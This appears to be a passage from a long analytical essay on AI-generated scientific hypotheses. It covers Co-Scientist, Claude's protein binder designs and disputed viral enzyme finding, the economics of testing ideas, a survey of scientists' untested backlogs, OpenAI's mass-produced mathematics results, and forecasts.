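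The one remaining step was to realise that the heads could join with tails outside the cell, which specialists who knew the 2023 paper well had not seen immediately. Co-Scientist may have taken this step only because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. That would still be useful to a laboratory, since people who know a field well can find its assumptions hard to notice, but it is different from working out the whole mechanism from scratch.

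Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's decade is misleading. The team spent much of the decade on experiments that established the mechanism, whereas Co-Scientist produced five possibilities and had no way to find out which was correct. The researchers had also learned from their own work which question to ask and that it had an answer. Tiago Costa, another leader of the team, gave a more modest estimate, saying that an AI assistant might let scientists start a 100-metre race from the 30-metre mark.

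Rediscovering unpublished findings is a promising test because the answer is already known, which avoids a long wait for new experiments. But one case is not enough. A proper trial would collect sealed findings from many laboratories and report every result, including the misses. People outside those laboratories would have to write the questions so that the wording did not hint at the answers. The trial would also need a human baseline. Nobody seems to have asked other microbiologists, who might also have guessed the answer if given the same papers and two days.

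Like the comparisons with published papers, such a test would count a better idea as a miss. A later use of Co-Scientist is more relevant to whether it can offer something researchers lack. 张 reports that Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to break up condensates, which are droplets of molecules inside cells. Co-Scientist suggested the opposite, sticking them together so that they trap certain proteins and perhaps stop the cell from reading *MYC*, a gene involved in many cancers. The company's researchers had never considered this and found the concept attractive. 张 does not say whether it works.

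### The work that people did

*Nature* published the two papers with an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". The title fairly describes Co-Scientist and Robin, because people chose the diseases, carried out every experiment and decided when a result was worth pursuing. Both teams say they designed their systems to work with scientists and that a scientist would always be involved.

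Robin writes only outlines of experiments, so FutureHouse's scientists had to turn them into detailed procedures. Finch also depended heavily on experts to write its instructions, and Stuff reports that it did less well on questions about statistics and bioinformatics, while Robin's literature agents beat general-purpose models at their own task. The order of Robin's steps hardly varied, so the team replaced the agent that controlled them with a fixed program. A person still needed to check the analysis, because a laboratory that relied on the 7.5-fold figure instead of the 1.75-fold one might have expected far too much from ripasudil.

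Newer systems have similar problems. Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, said that AI-written protocols look complete but are often unreliable, and compared using one to making a soufflé from a recipe with no experience of cooking. A Stanford geneticist gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region, and found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after the geneticist corrected it.

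The *Nature* papers describe systems built on models from 2024 and 2025, and better models may fix several of the weaknesses, such as poor data analysis. The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI could never do good science alone, which is what "cannot" literally implies. An AI can also need people for the rest of the work and still have better hypotheses than they do. In the liver study, Peltz chose the field, wrote the prompt and led the experiments, and the AI did better only at choosing the targets.

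## Claude's protein designs and its disputed enzyme finding

The liver study compared only five drug targets. Designed proteins are much quicker to make and measure. In August 2026, Anthropic published results for 1,320 of them, including some aimed at targets for which people had competed in the same laboratory. A month later, the company announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses. Biologists disagree about how much Claude found and whether someone else had found it first.

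### A binder as a small hypothesis

A binder is a protein that sticks to a particular target, usually another protein. Most antibody cancer drugs are binders, according to Adaptyv, a company that tested Claude's designs and had run the earlier competitions. Each of Claude's designs is a chain of 50 to 120 amino acids, and the hypothesis is that it will bind the target, which a laboratory can test by making the protein. These hypotheses are much narrower than those of Co-Scientist and Robin, because a success shows only that the protein binds, not that it would treat a disease.

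*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided the work between people and Claude. People chose 16 targets, wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words, paid for computing and supplied papers to read. After that, they made no design decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview read about each target, chose which part of its surface to bind, installed the design software and decided how to combine the programs.

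Existing programs did most of the molecular design. Some generate a shape that might fit the target, and others choose amino acids that should fold into that shape. A third group predicts how the finished protein and the target would fit together and gives each prediction a confidence score. Claude ran these programs, discarded weak candidates, improved the better ones and returned 30 ranked designs for each target.

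The prompt also specified how to calculate the ranking score, which Anthropic had already checked on public data, and required shapes from seven different generators, so Claude did not make these important choices itself. Claude's rankings followed the score closely and identified binders about as well, but no better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an agent can do the work of a specialist who runs these tools, but weaker evidence that Claude has better ideas about proteins than the tools provide.

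### Hit rates and failures

Adaptyv and a second company, Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how Claude had ranked them. One target clumped during the tests, so the results cover the other 15. Claude produced binders for 14 of these, and 354 of the 1,320 designs bound (26.8%).

| Setup | Model | Targets | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
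| All targets in one 48-hour session | Opus 4.8 | 13 | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| All targets in one 48-hour session | Mythos Preview | 13 | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| One target per 24-hour session | Mythos Preview | 15 | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| One target per 24-hour session | Opus 4.8 | 2 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

The last row covers only two difficult targets, so it does not show that Opus 4.8 performs poorly when given one target at a time. Mythos Preview did better with separate sessions even on the 13 targets that both setups shared, but the separate sessions gave each target 2.8 times as much compute, which could explain the improvement.

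Success depended more on the target than on the model or the setup. Seventy-two of 90 designs bound TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, but none of 90 bound MBP, a bacterial protein. A known MBP binder worked in the same test, so the problem was with Claude's designs. Only three of 90 designs bound BBF-14, an artificial protein with no natural partners, and one of 30 bound the enzyme 15-PGDH. Confidence scores did little to predict these failures. Median scores for the three targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two targets on which Claude did well.

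Claude had more success on TNFα, an inflammation protein against which several earlier design efforts had reported no binders. Twelve of 150 designs bound, all from Opus 4.8. But these twelve used only four underlying shapes, so they are closer to four independent successes than to twelve. Across the whole experiment, such repetition made little difference to the success rate. When only the best-ranked design for each shape is counted, 200 of 809 bound (24.7%).

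Claude's rankings of designs for the same target were useful. In the three larger campaigns, the design that Claude ranked first bound in 20 of 41 lists (49%), compared with 28% of all the designs in those lists. A laboratory that could run only one test per target would have had a much better chance of finding a design that binds by following the ranking.

### The human baseline for RBX1

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) compares Claude's hit rates with a typical rate of 10–15%, which the company calculated from a public database. That rate is a poor baseline because it combines different targets, and hit rates vary greatly between targets. A better comparison uses the six targets for which Adaptyv had held open competitions or hackathons. The table counts only competition proteins that entrants had designed from scratch, leaving out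 antibodies and very short chains.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (3.7%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

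Claude's lead is statistically significant on the first four targets but could be due to chance on the last two. The TREM2 baseline was not entirely human, because teams of AI agents also took part in that hackathon.

The largest gap between Claude and the competition's entrants is on RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Anthropic's post gives success rates of 40% for Claude and 3.7% for the average entrant. The 40% comes from Claude's best campaign, in which 12 of 30 designs bound. In the other two campaigns, 16 of 60 did (27%). If we count binders as the competition's organisers did, using only Adaptyv's measurements, Claude's overall rate is 26%. Choosing the best campaign exaggerates Claude's lead, but even 26% is about seven times the entrants' average.

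That average is a weak baseline for a laboratory deciding whether to hire an expert or use Claude. The competitions attracted both experts and non-experts, so a few good teams could have had a much higher hit rate than the average. For example, if one team had submitted 15 of the 245 designs, including five of the nine binders, its hit rate would have been 33%, about the same as Claude's.

Comparing the best designs from each side avoids this problem. Binding strength has a standard measure, K_D, which is the concentration of target at which half the binder's sites are occupied. A lower K_D means tighter binding:

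share of sites occupied = c / (c + K_D)

Anthropic had the competition's winning protein remade and tested alongside Claude's designs. The winner had a K_D of 45 nanomolar, while the protein that Mythos Preview had ranked first in its single-target campaign had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar. At a free target concentration of 10 nanomolar, the winner would have about 18% of its sites occupied, compared with about 72% for Claude's protein.

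This is better evidence than the hit rates, because the human side had 245 attempts at an outstanding design and Claude had 90. Claude had also picked the design before anyone tested it. The size of the lead is less certain. The competition's winning design had measured 26 nanomolar in the competition itself, and combining all the measurements of Claude's design gives 7.0 nanomolar, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 12. The first choice from Opus 4.8's campaign measured 30 nanomolar, roughly level with the winner.

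Claude had one clear advantage over the entrants because its reading material covered the results of four of the six competitions, including the one for RBX1. Those results could have helped it choose which tools to use and which surfaces to target. It was not copying earlier winners, since it had to reject designs that resembled known proteins, and a later search found few resemblances.

People also did better than Claude on one target. The best binder from the Nipah competition bound more tightly than any of Claude's, apparently because the best entrants had aimed at a different part of the protein.

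Anthropic's post says that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". The technical report is more cautious, and the evidence supports the cautious version. Shanehsazzadeh ran no matched campaign with human experts and does not claim that Claude's designs are better than those an expert would produce with the same tools and budget. A direct test would give several experts the same software, computing and reading material, ask each for 30 ranked designs, and have the same laboratory test all the designs blind.

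### Comparing hit rates between experiments

Hit rates from separate experiments are hard to compare. Suppose another company's model designed proteins for five targets and 10% of the proteins bound.

This would not mean that Claude was more than twice as good at designing proteins, because the other company might have chosen harder targets. Hit rates depend heavily on the target. Claude's was 65% on its three best targets together but only 6% on MBP, BBF-14, 15-PGDH, TNFα and EGFR together. Hit rates also depend on how strongly a protein must bind to count as a hit and on how many candidates the designers discard before testing.

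The two models might also have done different parts of the work. Claude ran specialised programs that generated the protein shapes. If the other model worked out its designs without such programs, its experiment would more directly test a language model's own ideas about proteins, and a lower hit rate could be the greater achievement. A fair comparison would give both models the same targets and tools.

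### A repeating pattern beside a known enzyme

Anthropic's second result came from a search through DNA data. CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, contains a row of DNA repeats with short sequences between them. The cell copies these sequences into RNA guides, which direct a protein to matching DNA. Biologists look for similar systems because some could become new gene-editing tools.

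Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems containing these enzymes. Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. In each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

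An agent made the announced finding while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The system occurs in phages and has three parts: the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

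Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but says that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the repeats and the accessory protein. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats are evidently active. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these RNAs, and they do not know what the system does.

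### Whether noticing the pattern was the easy part

Some biologists objected to the announcement. According to *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, one wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

The history of CRISPR supports this objection. Researchers reported its repeats in 1987 but took two decades to show by experiment that they are part of an immune system. More recently, according to the McGovern Institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a team led by the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang found TIGR-Tas by searching for proteins that share a structural feature of the CRISPR protein Cas9. The team also found CRISPR-like repeats and showed that these encode RNA guides, which Anthropic has not done for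 ART.

Claude's finding does suggest a hypothesis. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's preprint on the search, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues propose that a collection of different RNAs directs the enzyme. An experiment could disprove this, for example by showing that those RNAs have no effect on the enzyme. Until someone runs it, ART is an untested idea with good supporting observations, at the same stage as a binder design that has not yet been tested in the laboratory.

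Anthropic argues that only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and that all of them can be programmed to cut, copy or paste DNA. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but less so than it first appears, because biologists study programmable systems intensively for their usefulness and may not have examined similar arrangements with a dull function or none.

The objection is less convincing if it means that the search had no value. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary software looks for features specified in advance, so experts still have to check the results for anything unexpected, and there is too much data for them to do so. An agent that notices oddities could take over some of this work. According to 张, Zhang reviewed the material, called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology, and said that such repeats deserve further study. Noticing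 them could still be the easier part of the job.

Repeats may be an unusually favourable case, since programs that scan genomes for repeated DNA have existed for years. An oddity that no standard program could detect would better demonstrate Yoon and colleagues' argument.

### The Copenhagen team's claim

A researcher at the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude was the first to find the viral DNA pattern. He says his unpublished doctoral work had already described it, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022.

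If so, ART can still be new to the published literature, which is all an agent can check by searching it. "First to notice" is a stronger claim, because it also requires that nobody had already seen ART without publishing it.

A second part of the dispute, whether Claude had already seen the Copenhagen team's research, matters more for judging what Claude can do. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen researcher said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. If Claude had no access to that research during the search or in its training, the match counts in its favour, as with Co-Scientist and the Imperial College team, because Claude would have reached independently, in under a day, something that specialists considered worth years of study. If the research was in Claude's training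 data, the match would show very little.

Whether work shared with a chatbot enters the training data depends on the user's settings, the company's policies and when the model was trained. Yoon and colleagues also provide some evidence that Claude recognised the pattern directly. The session transcripts show an agent examining the DNA and identifying the repeats, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

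The agent is therefore unlikely to have simply recited a description it had read, but something learned in training could still have led it to look beside that enzyme or to treat the repeats as important. Anthropic could test this by checking its training data for the Copenhagen material and rerunning the agent's search with a model trained before the team began sharing that material. Dated drafts of the doctoral work would help settle who noticed the pattern first. No public evidence appears to have resolved either question by early December 2026.

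### Credit for a discovery

Anthropic's post says Claude made the discovery "autonomously", with only high-level direction from its scientists. That fairly describes the 21.5-hour search, but not the whole project. People chose to look at reverse transcriptases, a family that had already produced useful tools. They also reviewed the 19 reports, chose what to pursue and ran the laboratory experiments. 张 reports that Anthropic limits the AI's role to searching the data, screening candidates and organising hypotheses.

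The author lists on Anthropic's two papers do little to show who contributed what. The binder report lists Claude Science, the company's research software, as first author, although existing programs generated the proteins. The enzyme preprint's title credits AI agents with the discovery, but only people are listed as authors.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can be a discoverer. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman describe what they call Cognitivism, the view that a discoverer needs capacities such as awareness of its own thinking or an understanding that is not confined to one domain. On that view, current AI systems cannot make discoveries. Duede and Friedman reject Cognitivism and argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with a gap in knowledge. By their standard, an AI could deserve credit, but ART would qualify only in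 part, because the gap in knowledge about its function remains.

MIT Technology Review reports a different objection, that presenting an AI as the discoverer misrepresents science, because new knowledge comes from many people and a growing set of tools. The binder experiment's results, for example, depended on Claude, the researchers who built the design programs, the person who wrote the prompt and two testing companies.

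A laboratory deciding what to pay for needs to know which steps the AI performed and how often they succeeded, even if the philosophical question remains open. Shanehsazzadeh reports the outcome of every interpretable design, including the failures, so others can calculate a hit rate and see which results it is based on. A comparable account of the enzyme search would cover all 19 reports and show which patterns were already known, which the reviewers rejected and which later held up in experiments. It would also compare them with what human specialists found in the same database.

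## When AI hypotheses pay: the cost of testing and the backlog of untested ideas

A laboratory can profit from AI hypotheses that succeed less often than its own scientists' if they are cheap to produce and test. But when each test is expensive, even a slightly lower success rate can cost more than the laboratory saves on producing ideas, so AI hypotheses that are nearly as good as human ones may not be worth using.

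### The hit rate at which costs are equal

The cost per confirmed hypothesis is:

cost per confirmed hypothesis = (g + s + t) / h

Here g, s and t are the costs of generating, screening and testing one idea, and h is the hit rate. If one idea in ten succeeds, a laboratory has to pay for ten ideas, on average, to get one confirmation. The formula assumes that the laboratory tests every idea it screens. If it tests only one in five, g and s must be the costs of generating and screening five ideas.

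In an invented example, a human idea costs $5,000 to produce and succeeds 10% of the time. An AI idea costs $50 to generate and $500 to screen, and succeeds 8% of the time. The AI's break-even hit rate is the one at which both sources cost the same per confirmation:

break-even AI hit rate = human hit rate × (cost of an AI idea and its test) / (cost of a human idea and its test)

| Cost of one test (invented case) | Cost per confirmed human hypothesis | Cost per confirmed AI hypothesis | Break-even AI hit rate |
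|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $55,000 | $13,125 | 1.9% |
| $17,250 | $222,500 | $222,500 | 8.0% |
| $50,000 | $550,000 | $631,875 | 9.2% |

When a test costs $500, the AI could succeed only a fifth as often as people and still be cheaper, but at $50,000 it has to succeed almost as often. The break-even success rate rises towards the human rate of 10% as tests get more expensive, but stays below it because the AI's ideas cost less to produce.

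Real AI ideas can cost far less than $50. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares several ways of generating research ideas, reports costs of about $0.03 to $0.19 per idea, though these figures do not fully count failed attempts. In the Stanford trial, people received $300 for each idea and about $2,600 for carrying one out. By a rough estimate, even free AI ideas would have had to succeed about 90% as often as the human ones to break even.

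Screening ideas can cost much more than generating them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve on the method in an existing paper. The researchers went through about ten ideas to find one that worked, rejecting some after reading them and others after testing them. They also mention another project in which about 5,000 AI ideas led to 21 genuine innovations, or one for every 238 ideas. Generating 238 ideas at $0.19 each would cost about $45. Reading them would take a researcher about three working weeks at half an hour each, the time reviewers spent in the Stanford trial.

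Careful screening pays only when tests are expensive. Suppose the laboratory in the invented example screens ten AI ideas for every one it tests, which raises the hit rate from 8% to 12% and brings the cost of generation and screening to $5,500 per test. If a test costs $50,000, the cost per confirmation falls from $631,875 to $462,500, which is less than for human ideas. If a test costs $500, the cost per confirmation rises from $13,125 to $50,000, so the laboratory would do better to test every idea.

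A low break-even rate can also be misleading if the test is unreliable. With a $500 test, the AI needs a hit rate of only 1.9%, which is below the usual 5% false-positive rate. An AI whose hypotheses were all false could therefore appear to exceed the break-even rate. Repeating each successful test would reduce false confirmations to about 0.25%, and only a few tests would need repeating.

Some projects do not separate the cost of generating ideas from the cost of testing them. In the $18,000 agent run on weak-to-strong supervision, for example, the agents did both in one continuous process, so only the total cost is meaningful.

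### What a confirmation is worth

Confirmed hypotheses are rarely equally valuable, and the cost per confirmation doesn't measure that difference. Suppose that, with the $500 test, a confirmed AI hypothesis is worth $20,000 and a confirmed human one $100,000. The laboratory would spend $13,125 per confirmed AI hypothesis, for a return of 52%, and $55,000 per confirmed human one, for a return of 82%. People would then be the better investment, although each of their confirmations costs about four times as much.

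A laboratory that only tried to minimise this cost would end up testing claims that were almost certainly true, and would learn very little.

An idea that costs nothing to generate can also be too expensive to test. If 8% of tests confirm the idea and each test costs $50,000, a confirmation has to be worth at least $625,000 to justify the experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that a laboratory should choose what to test by plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Reducing uncertainty matters because a negative result can be valuable too, for instance if it rules out a whole class of drugs.

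*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes markets in which people could evaluate, price and trade AI proposals before anyone tests them. In principle, a buyer should pay up to the value of a confirmation times the chance of getting one, minus the cost of the test. That chance is hard to estimate. Reviewers in the Stanford trial could hardly do it, so a market that relied on similar judgments might mostly reward persuasive writing. A market would probably work better in fields where models can learn from thousands of past results, but tests in those fields tend to be cheap already.

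### The Google survey of scientists

The main evidence on how AI has changed the balance between ideas and tests comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its findings about untested hypotheses come from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The researchers also analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

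| Survey answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| AI saves them time | About 75% |
| Their main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| AI encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work | Nearly 50% |
| They spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking AI output | 89% of those who save time |
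| They spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking AI output | 46% of those who save time |

The average saving was about 6.9 hours a week, so someone who spent a quarter of that on checking would have just over five hours left. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that checking means reading a proof or code in mathematics or computer science, but can mean a laboratory experiment in the life sciences. When checking the AI's output requires an experiment, it is the same work as testing the hypothesis.

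According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the survey, 24% of scientists named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint, making it the most common answer. The share was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. Scientists put about a fifth of the time they saved, or roughly 1.4 hours a week, into this work. In many fields they already spent nearly eight hours a week on it, so the extra time would increase testing by perhaps 17%, and by less if equipment or materials were the limit.

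These are the scientists' own estimates. Few people know how long a task would have taken them without AI, so the 6.9 hours could be well off. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also points out that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Nearly 47% of the participants used AI every day. Daily Caller News Foundation reports that in a poll by the journal *Nature*, only 25% of scientists did, and 34% never used it. More of the scientists in that poll thought AI was harming research (31%) than helping it (23%). The two surveys may have covered different countries and fields, but the gap is so large that the Google figures probably overstate how much a typical scientist uses AI.

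Google also sells AI, so it has a reason to welcome a large estimate of time saved. The growing backlog is a less flattering result and so perhaps easier to believe. But it agrees with an argument Google DeepMind had already made in July in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which describes testing as the new bottleneck and calls for more public spending on laboratories. Juan Mateos-Garcia, one of the survey's leaders, was among the experts who contributed to that essay, so the survey and the essay are not independent.

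The 41% figure does not establish that AI caused the backlogs. A laboratory that loses staff or funding will also have more hypotheses waiting. The survey also did not measure whether the backlogged hypotheses were any good. Codreanu told Gamble that he suspects many are worth considering, because scientists had bothered to add them to the list.

### Whether a backlog is a problem

DeepTech深科技 gives an example of a laboratory that used to have ten promising ideas a month and tested eight. With AI it has 100 ideas a month but can test only ten, leaving 90 untested.

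Those 90 ideas may still be useful, because the laboratory can now be more selective. If the AI's ideas are as good and as varied as the old ones, the benefit depends on selection accuracy. Under the normal model used for best-of-N, with an accuracy of 0.5, the longer list would raise the tested ideas from 0.16 to 0.87 standard deviations above the laboratory's average idea. With an accuracy of zero, the laboratory would gain only the two extra tests.

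A backlog therefore makes good judgment more valuable. Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist who works on Google's Co-Scientist, told R&D World that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. That shift is compatible with the survey, because a laboratory has to choose carefully only if it can't test everything.

When a laboratory has a backlog of untested ideas and can run only a fixed number of experiments a year, testing one idea means giving up a test of another. An AI hypothesis is then worth testing only if it is better than the idea it displaces, and the money saved on producing it hardly matters.

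### The pull towards safer questions

More than 60% of the scientists surveyed said that AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. Yet nearly half said it encouraged safer projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. Gamble suggests that the broadening applies to whole fields and the caution to scientists' own choices. For example, a biologist might learn about a useful method from physics and apply it to an easy question.

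The cost of testing could produce this pattern even if AI models were not biased towards safe ideas. In the invented example, AI is the cheaper source of hypotheses only when a test costs less than $17,250. A scientist trying to get the most out of AI would therefore move towards questions with cheap, quick tests. DeepTech深科技 compares this to searching under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

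Scientists may also prefer safer work. In the Chicago survey, they were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that seemed likely to be true than ones that seemed novel. If so, easily generated ideas would give them more safe options without making them more cautious. The survey by Codreanu and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because it records how scientists think AI has affected their choices, not what they would have chosen without it.

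### Faster ideas and better ideas

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies Amdahl's law, an engineering rule that speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by just under 5%.

This is a good argument against expecting much from faster ideas, but it does not apply to better ones. Better hypotheses save time in the other 95% of the work because the laboratory runs fewer failed experiments. In the invented example with a $50,000 test, making the AI's ideas free would save $6,875 per confirmation, or about 1%, while doubling their hit rate to 16% would save nearly $316,000.

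Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, is more optimistic. The supply of talented, highly trained people has always limited research, and Smith argues that AI removes this limit because anyone with enough computer chips can run more agents on many questions at once. That seems right for research that agents can complete on a computer. In a field that depends on experiments, more agents would mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas unless they also made the experiments cheaper or chose them better. Smith expects rapid progress over the next few decades but describes the results so far as minor and preliminary.

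Cheap testing does not guarantee good research either, because the quality of the ideas can again become the limit. Economists test many of their ideas by analysing existing data, which an AI can do itself. Yet in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, only 7 of 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea quality and execution. Weaker ideas accounted for about 71% of the overall gap between AI and human papers.

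### Mathematics as the cheap extreme

Tests are cheapest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof if someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

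Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. They report that each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

The model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 5.9%. If the unsolved problems took as much computing as the solved ones, these figures give a rough cost of $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true cost would be higher if the model worked longer on the problems it failed to solve. The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking.

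Counting failed attempts can greatly increase the cost per solution. In an earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI put the cost of finding solutions to ten problems at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. Willison (2026), who read the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If the success rate had been the same 5.9% and OpenAI had spent the same amount on every problem, each solution would have cost about $3,400 instead of $200.

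Even in mathematics, checking results takes some human work. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The other results need a careful reader. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 more.

The release is strong evidence that AI can solve open problems, but not that it can choose them, because people had posed the problems. Many were conjectures, which are hypotheses that nobody had proved or disproved, so the model was testing human hypotheses. It refuted some of them, since 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Biologists in the survey had more ideas than they could test, and AI may have added to that backlog. Mathematicians also had a backlog, built up over decades, and AI cleared part of it by reducing the work needed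 to test each idea.

The solutions may take a long time to have practical uses. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but has no doubt that some uses would follow if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 cases. Reading could then become the bottleneck. Thang Luong, who leads work on AI proofs at Google DeepMind, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them.

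### What firms and funders pay for

Several organisations are spending money on testing, as we would expect if tests are the main constraint. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. It also gives outside scientists access to Co-Scientist and funding for experiments to test its hypotheses. Anthropic has built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to DeepTech深科技. Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them.

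This spending is consistent with a testing bottleneck, but it is not a clean measure of what AI hypotheses are worth, because AI companies also want experimental data to improve their models and successful discoveries to advertise them. There appears to be little public evidence of anyone buying AI hypotheses separately from software or experiments, so they have no market price.

Drug developers are at least willing to work with AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced early results from partnerships with six organisations developing medicines. A summary that Smith quotes lists about 35,000 antibody designs and antibodies that bind more than ten times as tightly, but also an 89% cut in the time taken to review manufacturing records. Faster review could be worth a lot to a company, but it doesn't involve a new hypothesis. According to the summary, the work is still largely preclinical,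 so nobody yet knows how many of the designs will become treatments.

Automation will not make every test cheap. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Robots also can't make cells grow faster.

For some narrow hypotheses, though, the price of a test may already be falling sharply. In July, the National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory where AI will design proteins and automated equipment will make and test them. The plan is to cover more than 300,000 proteins in four years. If the grant paid for everything, that would be less than $67 per protein. At that price, the AI in the invented example would need a hit rate of only 1.2% to be cheaper than people.

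## Forecasts, and how to write a question that can be settled

A funder choosing between more laboratories and more researchers would like to know when AI hypotheses will outperform human ones. The closest forecasts described below, from surveys and published predictions, are about scientific results, AI that could replace researchers, or the speed of AI progress. None is about exactly when AI hypotheses will outperform human ones, though a public forecasting site such as Metaculus may have a question on it.

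One forecast has unusually strict criteria. According to the State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, the annual review predicted in 2025 that an AI agent would make a meaningful discovery from start to finish. A person may choose the broad field and provide a laboratory, but may not supply the central idea. These rules are good for deciding who deserves credit, but they include no human baseline, so an agent with one good idea in 10,000 could fulfil the prediction in a field where people do far better.

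### Expert forecasts that events have overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, regularly surveys about 340 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. It also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the 2025 waves that covered science, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. Experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while superforecasters expected 45%. Drug sales are a poor measure of hypotheses because they also depend on chemistry, clinical trials and prices.

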